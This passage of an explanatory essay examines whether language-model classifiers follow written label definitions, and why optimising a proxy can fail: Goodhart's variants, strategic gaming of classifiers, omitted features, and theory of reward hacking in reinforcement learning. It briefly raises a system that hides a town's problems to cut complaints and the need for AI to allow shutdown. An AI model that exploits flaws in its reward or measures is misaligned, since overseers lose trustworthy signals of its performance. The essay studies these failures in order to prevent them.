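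Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, looked more closely at what models do when name and definition conflict. They rearranged each codebook so that every definition stood under another category's name. The definition of a rally might stand under "march", for example, and the definition of a march under "demonstration". If human coders had classified an article as a rally, the answer "march" follows the definition and the answer "rally" keeps the original mapping. Mishra and colleagues tried ten such rearrangements on 1,000 texts from each of three collections, with these results for Mistral-7B:

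| Texts | Followed the definition | Kept the original mapping | Chose another category | Gave no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 categories) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Political violence in Pakistan (12) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos (49) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

A model that chose among the eight protest categories at random would follow the definition 12.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than Mistral did.

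The rearranged definitions did affect Mistral's answers, though. Its weighted F1 on the Pakistani reports was about 0.55 with the normal codebook, so the drop to 20.93 percent means that many answers changed, mostly to categories that matched neither the name nor the definition. The protest figure is also hard to interpret, because a baseline that Halterman and Keith report for the same collection implies that about 65 percent of the articles belong to one category. A model that favoured this category regardless of the article would often seem to be keeping the original mapping.

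A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did somewhat better on two of the collections. In a smaller test with 200 texts and one rearrangement, it followed the definition for 24.5 percent of the protest articles, 24.5 percent of the violence reports and none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original mapping for 57.0, 45.0 and 49.5 percent, respectively.

One objection to all these tests is that no real codebook calls a rally a march. A person who saw such an entry might reasonably take it for a misprint and follow the name instead of the definition. Mishra and colleagues present the rearrangement only as a diagnostic, and note that it doesn't test whether a model can learn a new boundary for a category.

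Another of Halterman and Keith's tests avoids this problem by leaving the names unchanged. They added a note to a category's entry saying that it doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. A model should reject the category only when both additions are present, and it passes if it answers correctly with both, with each one alone, and with neither. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B both did poorly. The test is contrived, but a model needs the same skill to apply a policy that exempts newsletters or satire. Halterman and Keith also found that, without any added text, Mistral-7B put a manifesto sentence in favour of education spending under "welfare", although that category's definition expressly excludes education.

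### What training and examples do

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular task, greatly improves accuracy. In Halterman and Keith's experiments, it raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82.

Mishra and colleagues repeated their rearrangement test after fine-tuning two models on each of the three collections. Accuracy with the normal codebook improved in all six cases. When the definitions were placed under other names, the models also used the names in their original sense more often in every case, by between 4.63 and 29.44 points. Both models followed the rearranged definitions less often than before on the protest articles. In the other four cases, the only reliable change was an improvement of 1.96 points, for Llama on the manifestos. Much as with the wolves and the snow, nothing in the training favoured the definition over the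 name, because the human labels always used each name in its original sense.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt has a stronger effect. For each new text, Mishra and colleagues searched the training set for the most similar texts and added 8 to 20 of them to the prompt, with their categories. Mistral's weighted F1 rose from 0.548 to 0.774 on the Pakistani reports and from 0.404 to 0.551 on the manifestos. But giving each text the most common category among the retrieved texts, without using a language model, achieved 74 to 93 percent of the gain.

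The examples also largely determined which mapping the model followed. When all the definitions had new names but the examples were still labeled with the old ones, Mistral scored at most 0.025 for following the new mapping. When the examples also used the new names, it scored between 0.485 and 0.704. So if a company rewrites its spam policy but leaves last year's examples in the prompt, the model may keep applying the old policy.

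### Which clauses change which errors

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) studied the effect of adding clauses to a definition. They collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research papers, social networks, official documents and language models, and identified 14 recurring elements. Their basic definition covers content that conveys malevolent intentions toward a group or individual because of characteristics attributed to the group. They then added elements such as a list of those characteristics, an exception for attacks on someone's personality or opinions, or a statement that hate speech can be implicit, as in irony and stereotypes.

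Researchers tested three open models on messages written to represent different types of hateful and harmless speech. Without any definition, Mistral-7B wrongly flagged 34.81 percent of the harmless messages that look hateful. It missed 18.75 percent of a group of hateful messages that includes less direct forms.

A definition with the exception cut false alarms to 23.26 percent but raised misses to 29.23 percent. Raising a classifier's threshold has the same effect, so the exception may only have made the model less likely to flag anything. A definition with the statement about implicit hate lowered false alarms to 28.36 percent and misses to 15.71 percent. Changing the threshold can't lower both, so this result is better evidence that the model used the content of the statement.

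The same clauses didn't help every model. On these messages, Llama-3 had a macro-F1 of 84.82 out of 100 with no definition and 80.14 with the best version of the basic definition. Definitions made it miss fewer hateful messages but flag more harmless ones. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3's training data included the test messages, which would explain why it did so well without a definition. Flan-T5, an older model, improved from 72.18 to 76.29. Even Llama-3 wrongly flagged 93.75 percent of the messages that condemned hate speech, such as one calling anyone who says they hate gay people a bigot. Since the effects vary so much between models, a policy refined on one model needs testing again on the next.

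### Classifiers that read a written policy

Several developers now train models to apply whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two such models, which reason about a text using a written policy and then classify it. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right for all of them. The larger model was correct on 46.3 percent of texts, compared with 32.5 percent for the general model it was built from and 43.2 percent for gpt-5-thinking.

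These figures look low partly because the scoring is strict. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each policy would be right on all five only 47 percent of the time. The gain of almost 14 points over the general model suggests that training can improve how well a model applies a policy, at least if it teaches the model to use the policy it receives rather than one fixed codebook. But the test measured accuracy, not whether editing a policy changes the model's answers in the right places.

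OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than these models. Reasoning about every message is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers in its own systems to choose which content to reason about.

Smaller models of this type have followed, including the 3-billion-parameter model in *Shieldstral* (2026). It turns each policy question into a yes-or-no question about a text or picture, and its reported F1 is 91.3 percent on a test with fine-grained categories. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses this model to apply the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. The model answers ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm, and every prompt includes the whole policy. This is sensible because the boundary of one category often depends on another. Halterman and Keith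 point out that a drone strike can seem to fit their codebook's definition of an assassination unless the model is also given the separate category for assassinations by drone.

The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) can write a short explanation that applies the user's policy and cites the categories a text violates. A human reviewer can check this explanation, but OpenAI warns that its own models' reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the policy they were given.

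### When the wording matters

Definitions help most when the distinctions between categories are fine. When He and colleagues merged their 15 categories into two, cooperation and conflict, the models had a macro-F1 of 0.893 with category names alone, and the enriched prompt raised it only to 0.914. With four categories, which also separated words from deeds, the enriched prompt raised it from 0.597 to 0.808. Most readers can tell conflict from cooperation without a codebook, but they would not guess from the word "yield" that the category includes the end of a hunger strike.

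Whether the category names already convey the distinctions matters more than the number of categories. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, replacing a bare list of names with the full codebook raised Llama-3.3-70B's weighted F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.591 to 0.704. That codebook distinguishes a riot from a violent political demonstration partly by whether the police are involved, which their names don't indicate. On the protest articles, the full codebook lowered the score slightly, from 0.664 to 0.652.

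Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scored the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4 scored 0.83 both with the correct definitions and with a subtly wrong set, in which a sentence "follows" if it is possibly true instead of necessarily true. When they attached the definitions to the wrong names, GPT-4 still averaged 0.74 against the original answers, whereas a model that followed the definitions perfectly would have scored about −0.2. For hate speech, where usage is less settled, the subtly wrong definitions lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.36.

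Because of this insensitivity, a model often gives the ordinary answer despite a slip in the definition. That helps a careless writer but is a problem for one who departs from ordinary usage on purpose, as ACLED does when it excludes strikes. However, unlike the three smaller models, GPT-4 declined to answer on the sentence task when the definitions were plainly wrong.

However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the other models in these experiments were open ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters. He and colleagues caution that larger frontier models may behave differently, so a company that uses one should run its own test. It can classify the same messages with only the word "spam" and then with the full policy, and have someone read the messages whose answers differ. If the policy exempts charities, the company should also test it with and without that exemption, and check that the answers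 change only for unsolicited mail from charities.

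## Why can a proxy that sorts cases well fail when it is maximised?

Suppose the email company's filter lets through only one unwanted advertisement in 10,000. That is excellent for sorting the mail that arrives on an ordinary day. Now suppose an advertiser gets hold of a copy of the filter. He has a program write 50,000 versions of one advertisement, runs them all through the filter, and sends the version with the lowest spam score. If each version has an independent one in 10,000 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of them does is

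1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.993.

The filter is as accurate as before and would still stop a version chosen at random 9,999 times in 10,000. But the advertiser doesn't choose at random. His chance of success rises from 1 percent with 100 versions to 63 percent with 10,000.

When a company sorts cases, its losses depend on the proxy's average error over the cases that arrive. When somebody searches for the highest score, the outcome depends on the proxy's error on the one case found. The strength of that search is called *optimisation pressure*. The search also favours cases that the proxy overrates, such as Diogenes's plucked fowl, which fit Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped.

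John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has described a condition under which such a search is harmless. Let u(s) be the true value of a case s and û(s) its proxy score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε on any available case. If ŝ has the highest proxy score and s* the highest true value, then

u(ŝ) ≥ û(ŝ) − ε ≥ û(s*) − ε ≥ u(s*) − 2ε.

If a proxy is within ε of the true score on every case a search can reach, maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε, however thorough the search. But a test on a sample measures only how close the proxy is on average. A proxy that is exact on 9,999 cases and overrates one by 1,000 points is off by an average of only 0.1 points, yet a thorough search may well return the one bad case.

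The people being classified often do the searching, as the advertiser does. An employer also searches when she hires the top scorer out of 1,000 applicants, and so does a training process when it adjusts a system's weights to raise the system's score. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a reference site about AI safety, describes this as selecting from a vast space of possibilities without listing them. Even if nobody intends harm, a process that looks for high scores will tend to find cases where the score is higher than it should be.

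### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write long programs whether or not the programs were useful.

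Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, argue that people use the name for several different mechanisms, and they distinguish four.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever a measure is inexact. Suppose an applicant's test score M is her ability G plus luck N. Both have an average of zero and follow bell curves of the same width, and they are independent. If she scores 4, her expected ability is only 2, because ability and luck enter the sum in the same way and so each accounts for half of it on average. More generally, if the variances of ability and luck are σ²_G and σ²_N, then

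E[G | M = m] = m × σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_N).

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant, because no inexact measure avoids it. It is fairly harmless here, because expected ability still rises by half a point for each point of the score. The employer should still hire the top scorer, but she should expect his ability to be lower than his score.

The top score is a worse guide if some scores are much noisier than others. Arbital gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, but a person who takes the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about 90 percent of the time and lose about $17 on average. She could correct for this by distrusting high estimates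 in proportion to their noise, if she knows how noisy each one is.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a search reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. It can also occur when the relationship is the same everywhere but people have described it too simply. A straight line may fit a curve well over the usual range and be badly wrong beyond it.

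*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing the goal. A teacher who raises her pupils' marks by altering the register hasn't taught them anything. If she coaches them in exam technique, their marks in two subjects may both rise, but the marks will then be a less reliable guide to what the pupils know. Selection alone doesn't cause this variant. A university that admits pupils with high marks, without affecting anyone's marks, can still suffer from the first two variants.

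*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another person with different aims. Suppose a purchasing department buys the lamps that score highest on a test, but the scores are consistently too high for some models and too low for others. A supplier who knows this can submit high-profit lamps that score too high and low-profit lamps that score too low. The department then tends to buy the high-profit lamps, although it never looked at profit and the supplier never altered a lamp. In other cases, the person who sets the measure creates the adversary by offering a reward. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras.

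### When stricter selection makes things worse

In the example of ability and luck, a higher score always meant higher expected ability. Whether this holds in other cases depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a company tests 1,000 applicants whose abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The test is exact for 990 of them, but a software fault adds 20 points to the scores of ten applicants at random. The correlation between score and ability is still about 0.82. If the company hires the top 100 scorers, it gets the ten with faulty scores and the 90 best of the rest, with an average ability of about 9.1. If it hires only the top ten, all of them have faulty scores, and their average ability is about 5, the same as if it had hired at random.

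El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study this effect in general in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Their measure is M = G + ξ, where ξ is an error independent of the goal G, and they calculate the correlation between M and G among only the cases with the highest M. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when this correlation falls to about zero, making further selection useless, and *strong* when it becomes negative, making further selection harmful.

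If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation between the proxy score and the goal among the top-scoring cases falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. The correlation becomes negative if the goal has a limited range and the error follows a power law, under which huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Among the top cases, those with higher scores then tend to be worse.

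Whether a measure's errors are bell-shaped or follow a power law makes a very large difference in practice. Suppose the measure's overall correlation with the goal is 0.99. With bell-shaped errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximate formula implies that the measure stays useful until someone selects about one case in 50 billion. With power-law errors, they warn that selecting fewer than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would then require a correlation of 0.99995.

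A correlation measured on ordinary cases is therefore not enough to determine how strictly one can safely select. That depends on how common very large errors are, which is difficult to learn from a sample because it may contain none. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also assume in these results that errors are independent of the goal. Without this assumption, they can construct cases where the error averages zero at every level of the goal, yet stricter selection makes the goal's expected value fall without limit.

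### When people respond to the classifier

People who know how a classifier works can change its inputs. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to admit promising pupils. Studies have found that children do better at school if their parents own many books, so the number of books looks like a useful proxy. But once parents know that the school counts books, they can buy more and leave them unread in the attic.

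Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and may change his features before Jury classifies him. Jury wants to give the answer that is right for his original features. Contestant scores 1 if Jury accepts him and −1 if it doesn't, minus an amount that depends on how he changed his features. He will therefore make a change that turns a rejection into an acceptance if it takes less than 2 off his score.

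If Jury knows the costs, it can sometimes allow for the gaming. Suppose each extra book costs 0.02 on this scale and the school wants to admit families who started with more than 100 books. If the school asks for 101 books, a family with two books will buy 99 more and get in. If it asks for 200, a family will buy the extra books only if it needs fewer than 100. The school then admits exactly the families who started with more than 100.

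This restores the school's accuracy, but a family with 110 books, which the school already wanted, now has to buy 90 more that it won't read. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the expected cost to people who deserve a favourable decision the *social burden*, and finds a general trade-off between this burden and the institution's accuracy.

The solution also requires costs to be similar for everyone. If books cost a wealthy family only half as much, it can start with ten, buy 190 and get in. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the model to people who value the outcome differently. It also criticises the costs for which Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method, because they require that changing between any two sets of features be free in at least one direction. This makes some sense for books, which people can give away, but is unrealistic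 in general. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable under a standard assumption.

They tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them labelled as spam. They assumed that spammers would lose income by removing links or phone numbers but would lose little by changing the number of words. Then they calculated how spammers would respond to each classifier. Their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the classifiers only slightly, and even when it was given somewhat inaccurate estimates of the spammers' losses. No real spammers took part, so the result depends on spammers responding roughly as the model predicts.

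Many organisations try to prevent gaming by keeping their classifiers secret. Hardt and colleagues don't think this is dependable, because details can leak and outsiders can learn a lot from the decisions.

Some responses to a classifier are welcome. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) uses a similar model for job applicants and describes them as improving their features. That description fits an applicant who takes a course, but not one who pays someone to write her CV. An employer who wants to encourage only the course-taking needs to know which features cause good work, and a classifier can predict well without that information.

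### What happens to features the proxy leaves out

A proxy can fail without noise or adversaries if it leaves out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of features, such as the happiness or safety of a town. True utility U and a cost function C both rise with every feature, and a state is feasible only if C is at most zero. Each feature i has a lowest possible value bᵢ. The proxy rises with every feature it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

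They prove that if an optimiser maximises the proxy and settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value in that state. Suppose some omitted feature were above its minimum. The optimiser could lower it slightly, which wouldn't affect the proxy but would free some resources. It could then use these to increase a feature that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy score. So the original state didn't have the highest possible score.

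Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If none of them can fall below zero, utility is highest when each is 5, for a total of 20. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers maximise only revenue and engagement. Those two each rise to about 7.1 and the other two fall to zero, which leaves true utility at about 14.1.

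The proof assumes that lowering any feature frees resources for the others, which isn't always true. If users leave a website that makes them miserable, its advertising revenue falls too, so an optimiser that maximises only revenue will tend to keep users reasonably content. The omitted features most at risk are those that use money, time or attention and contribute nothing to the measured ones.

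The lowest value of an omitted feature may be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition they call compactness. Roughly, it means that continuing to change the world in any one direction eventually makes it either infeasible or worse than any given level of utility. They prove that under this condition, maximising an incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily low utility if an omitted feature can fall far enough.

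### Neth's conditions for proxy failure

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the theorem about omitted features but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. It is too weak because the theorem shows only that maximising the proxy would be terrible if some feature could fall low enough, and perhaps it can't. It is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. For example, if U satisfies the condition, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵁ) doesn't, because it can't go below zero. Yet this function ranks all states in the same order as U, so maximising the same proxy leads to the same bad choice.

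Neth illustrates the problem with two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. True value is x + y, and a state is feasible if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state divides the 20 units of resources equally between happiness (x) and beauty (y), so 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10. Both features are then about 3.32, and their total is about 6.64. If a planner maximises happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure, beauty falls to zero, which still uses 2⁰ = 1 unit. Happiness rises until 2ˣ = 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25.

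Happiness alone might have sorted the towns perfectly. If wealthier towns have more of both features, with towns at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), ranking them by happiness puts them in the right order. The ranking fails when the planner starts creating towns with much more of one feature than the other.

Whether the planner does any harm depends on where she starts. A town at (3, 3) has a total of 6 and ends up worse off at 4.25. A town at (2, 2) has a total of 4 and ends up slightly better off. Neth proposes a condition for each way of judging the result:

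- *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't reach the best state.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then ends in a state worse than the present one.

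Minimal Balance holds for both towns, since the best state has a beauty of 3.32. Actual Balance holds only for the town at (3, 3), because no feasible state without beauty has a total above 4.25.

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest possible true value minus the true value reached by maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* subtracts the same amount from the present true value.

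| Starting state | Value at start | Value at end | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

The negative figure is a gain. Ideal proxy loss also indicates how much value it would be worth giving up to avoid the proxy. If the planner could learn the true value of every state and maximise that instead, she should do so as long as she gave up less than 2.40.

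Neth's conditions are easier to accept than compactness because they require less of the utility function. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from worse to better, and Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states. But Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because under it any state without the omitted feature would be worse than the present one. The theorem adds that the optimiser removes the feature. The condition is still useful because a planner can often tell whether it holds without an exact measure of beauty. She may not know how to compare two pleasant towns but still be sure that a town with no beauty would be worse than the one she has.

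All these results describe the end of the process and don't indicate how long it takes. Neth accepts that maximising a proxy can be beneficial for a while, and his example shows how the benefit turns into harm. Suppose the planner starts at (3, 3), first spends the 4 units of resources that nobody is using, and then takes resources from beauty:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
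| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Most of the improvement in the proxy comes early and does no harm. The final increase of 0.08 in happiness reduces beauty by one unit.

### Changing the proxy or stopping early

Neth considers three ways of avoiding proxy failure. The first is to require only that a decision-maker's preferences be consistent, for example that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. The appeal is that nobody would have to write down a utility function, because theorems in decision theory show that consistent preferences amount to maximising one. But consistency doesn't guarantee good aims, since the planner who cares only about happiness is perfectly consistent.

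A more promising approach is to change the proxy as circumstances change. At (4, 2), a small increase in happiness uses four times as many resources as the same increase in beauty, so a planner who noticed this would switch to maximising beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true utility it adds per unit of resources. They prove that a system reaches the best possible state if its designers keep updating the proxy to include the most and least sensitive features and the system holds all the others constant.

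Neth objects that this requires the designers to measure every feature and its effect on true utility. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Holding the other features constant is also difficult when nobody can measure them. If it were possible, it would work well, since with beauty fixed at 3, the planner would have stopped at 6.58, almost the best possible total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also have a version that lets the omitted features change, provided the system doesn't waste resources. This version guarantees improvement only while the system changes the world slowly enough for people to revise its proxy in time.

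Neth's third remedy, "chill optimization", requires less information, because the planner doesn't need to measure beauty or know the formula for true value. She maximises the best proxy she has, watches whether things are improving overall, and stops when they start to get worse. In the table, she would stop on seeing the total fall from 6.58 to 6, when the town is no worse off than at the start.

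Stopping early only works if she notices the decline in time and knows what caused it. If the effects took two more steps to appear, she would already be at 4.25. A flood could make the town worse while her policy was helping, and an economic boom could hide the policy's harm. An AI system must also let people switch it off. Neth thinks this problem is probably easier to solve than finding the right proxy for every situation, and he considers early stopping plausible for both public policy and AI.

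Early stopping is the most practical of the three, because people often recognise that a situation is getting worse before they can say exactly what they value about it. But that judgment can be mistaken. If the planner relies on residents' complaints, a system that maximises happiness scores might reduce complaints by making the town's problems harder to see. Arbital raises the same concern about rules that require a system to optimise only mildly or to stay close to familiar options. Such rules may help, but a powerful search could find any flaw in the definitions of "mild" or "familiar".

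### Definitions that survive any search

Wentworth thinks some concepts have what he calls a *true name*, a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended however hard anyone optimises for it.

His example is an electronic device that handles secret signals and gives off faint radio waves. Its engineers can't protect the secret just by making sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with it. Suppose the secret signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal R is X². The correlation is zero, because R is 1 both when X is −1 and when X is 1. But an eavesdropper who receives R can still tell whether X is 0.

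The engineers should instead aim for zero *mutual information*, defined as

I(X; R) = Σ p(x, r) log₂ [ p(x, r) / (p(x) p(r)) ],

where the sum covers every combination of secret and radio signal. It measures how many bits of information one signal carries about the other. In the example it is 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the secret. It is zero only if p(x, r) = p(x) p(r) for every combination, which means that each secret is exactly as likely after the eavesdropper hears the radio signal as it was before. No calculation on the radio signal can then improve his guess, so it doesn't matter how clever he is or how many methods he tries.

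Critics have replied that nobody can establish that the mutual information of a real device is zero. Engineers can only estimate it from a finite number of measurements. If two unconnected fair coins are each tossed three times and both happen to give heads, heads, tails, the estimated mutual information is 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. More tosses would bring the estimate closer to zero but would almost never make it exactly zero. In any physical device, one signal also almost certainly has some tiny influence on the other.

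Wentworth answers that an approximation is good enough if it holds everywhere, as in the 2ε result. Engineers need only one device with a small enough leak, which thick enough shielding can provide, rather than a method for calculating the mutual information of any device. This is reasonable, but "small enough" depends on what the eavesdropper can do. If each signal leaks a thousandth of a bit about the same 128-bit key, 128,000 signals could in principle leak all of it.

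A different objection is more damaging, because it applies even if the mutual information is exactly zero. Suppose the secret is a single bit, and the device's electricity use reveals a second, random bit. The radio signal is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use alone carries any information about the secret, but an eavesdropper who observes both can work it out every time. The definition of mutual information is correct, but the engineers have applied it to too few signals, much as the planner measured only happiness.

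Even so, the definition lets the engineers prove that the device is secure if their list of signals is complete, so they can concentrate on looking for signals they have missed. With zero correlation, they would also have to worry about unforeseen ways of analysing the signals on the list.

It is much less clear whether concepts such as good work or human well-being have true names. In Wentworth's example, a Soviet factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when they rewarded it for total weight. Competitive markets and sellers' reputations have since largely solved this problem without anyone writing down what a good nail is. Wentworth hopes researchers can find something similar for human values, perhaps a precise way of pointing to them instead of a list of what they are. His critics reply that markets work only under certain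 conditions, such as when sellers can't easily deceive buyers, and that people's values may be too inconsistent to define exactly. Wentworth thinks many subjects look messy until someone finds the right concepts, but he leaves open whether human values have a true name.

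## How much error can a training reward contain before it does harm?

Suppose the email company uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to answer customers' questions. The model is called a *policy*, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. Here the situation is a customer's question and the actions are the possible answers. In each round of training, a reward function scores some of the model's answers, and those that score above the model's current average become more likely.

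Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so the company learns its reward from people's choices. Its staff read pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, gives every answer a score. The spam filter's formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the difference x between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first. A one-point lead gives 73 percent and a two-point lead 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe this as the standard approach and say it usually takes a large and expensive set of choices. The score is a proxy reward, which will differ somewhere from the true reward, whatever the company cares about.

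### Hackable pairs of rewards

The strictest standard would be that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen creates some ties but never reverses a ranking.

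This holds only while the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also toss a coin and clean the attic on heads. That policy scores an average of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy score while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may act at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. The argument is simplest for policies that can choose between other policies at random at the start and then stick to the choice. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are both non-trivial and never disagree about which of two policies is better,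 so that they share a best policy and a worst one. Suppose also that, on the proxy, a third policy scores the same as a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the best policy and a 40 percent chance of the worst. On the true reward, it scores the same as a lottery with only a 40 percent chance of the best. A lottery with a 50 percent chance of the best is then worse than the third policy on the proxy and better on the true reward, which contradicts the assumption. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the rankings are identical.

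The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. But if the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem makes almost every practical reward hackable, but training on a hackable reward won't necessarily do harm. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A reward is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the disagreement and even if training never goes near those policies. The definition also counts disagreements in both directions. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because some policy would leave the dishes dirty but solve climate change, yet training does no harm by missing that policy.

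*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes reference points for judging how bad a result is. Performance is detrimental if it falls below the *baseline value*, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system. The further it falls from there towards the *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, the more catastrophic it is. A robot that knocks over a vase performs slightly below the baseline, while one that undid most of what people have built would be near the orthogonal value. In the coin-tossing example, both policies leave the house at least as clean as it would be without a robot, so neither is detrimental, even though the pair is hackable.

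### Why true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically when training on a proxy starts to reduce true reward. The paper describes a policy by its *occupancy*, roughly the share of time it spends on each action in each situation. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the reward for that action. The possible occupancies form a solid with flat faces, and training moves the policy's occupancy through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

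Suppose a robot starts by spending a third of its time in the attic, a third in the kitchen and a third idle. The proxy reward is 3 for the attic, 2 for the kitchen and 0 for idling, while the true values are 2, 3 and 0.

| | Attic | Kitchen | Idle | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| No idle time left | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Highest proxy reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 2 |

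At first, the fastest way to raise the proxy is mainly to cut idle time, which both rewards favour. Once no idle time is left, the point has reached a face of the solid, and the proxy can rise further only if the point moves along that face. This means moving time from the kitchen to the attic, which the proxy wrongly favours.

If the attic really were worth more than the kitchen, true reward would keep rising to the end, even if the amounts in the proxy were wrong. The proxy's error therefore does harm only if it reverses the direction of improvement along some face that training reaches. Karwowski and colleagues measure error by the angle between the two rewards, which is zero if they rank all policies alike and 180 degrees if they rank them in opposite orders. The angle in the table is 38 degrees. A reversal becomes more likely with a larger angle or more training.

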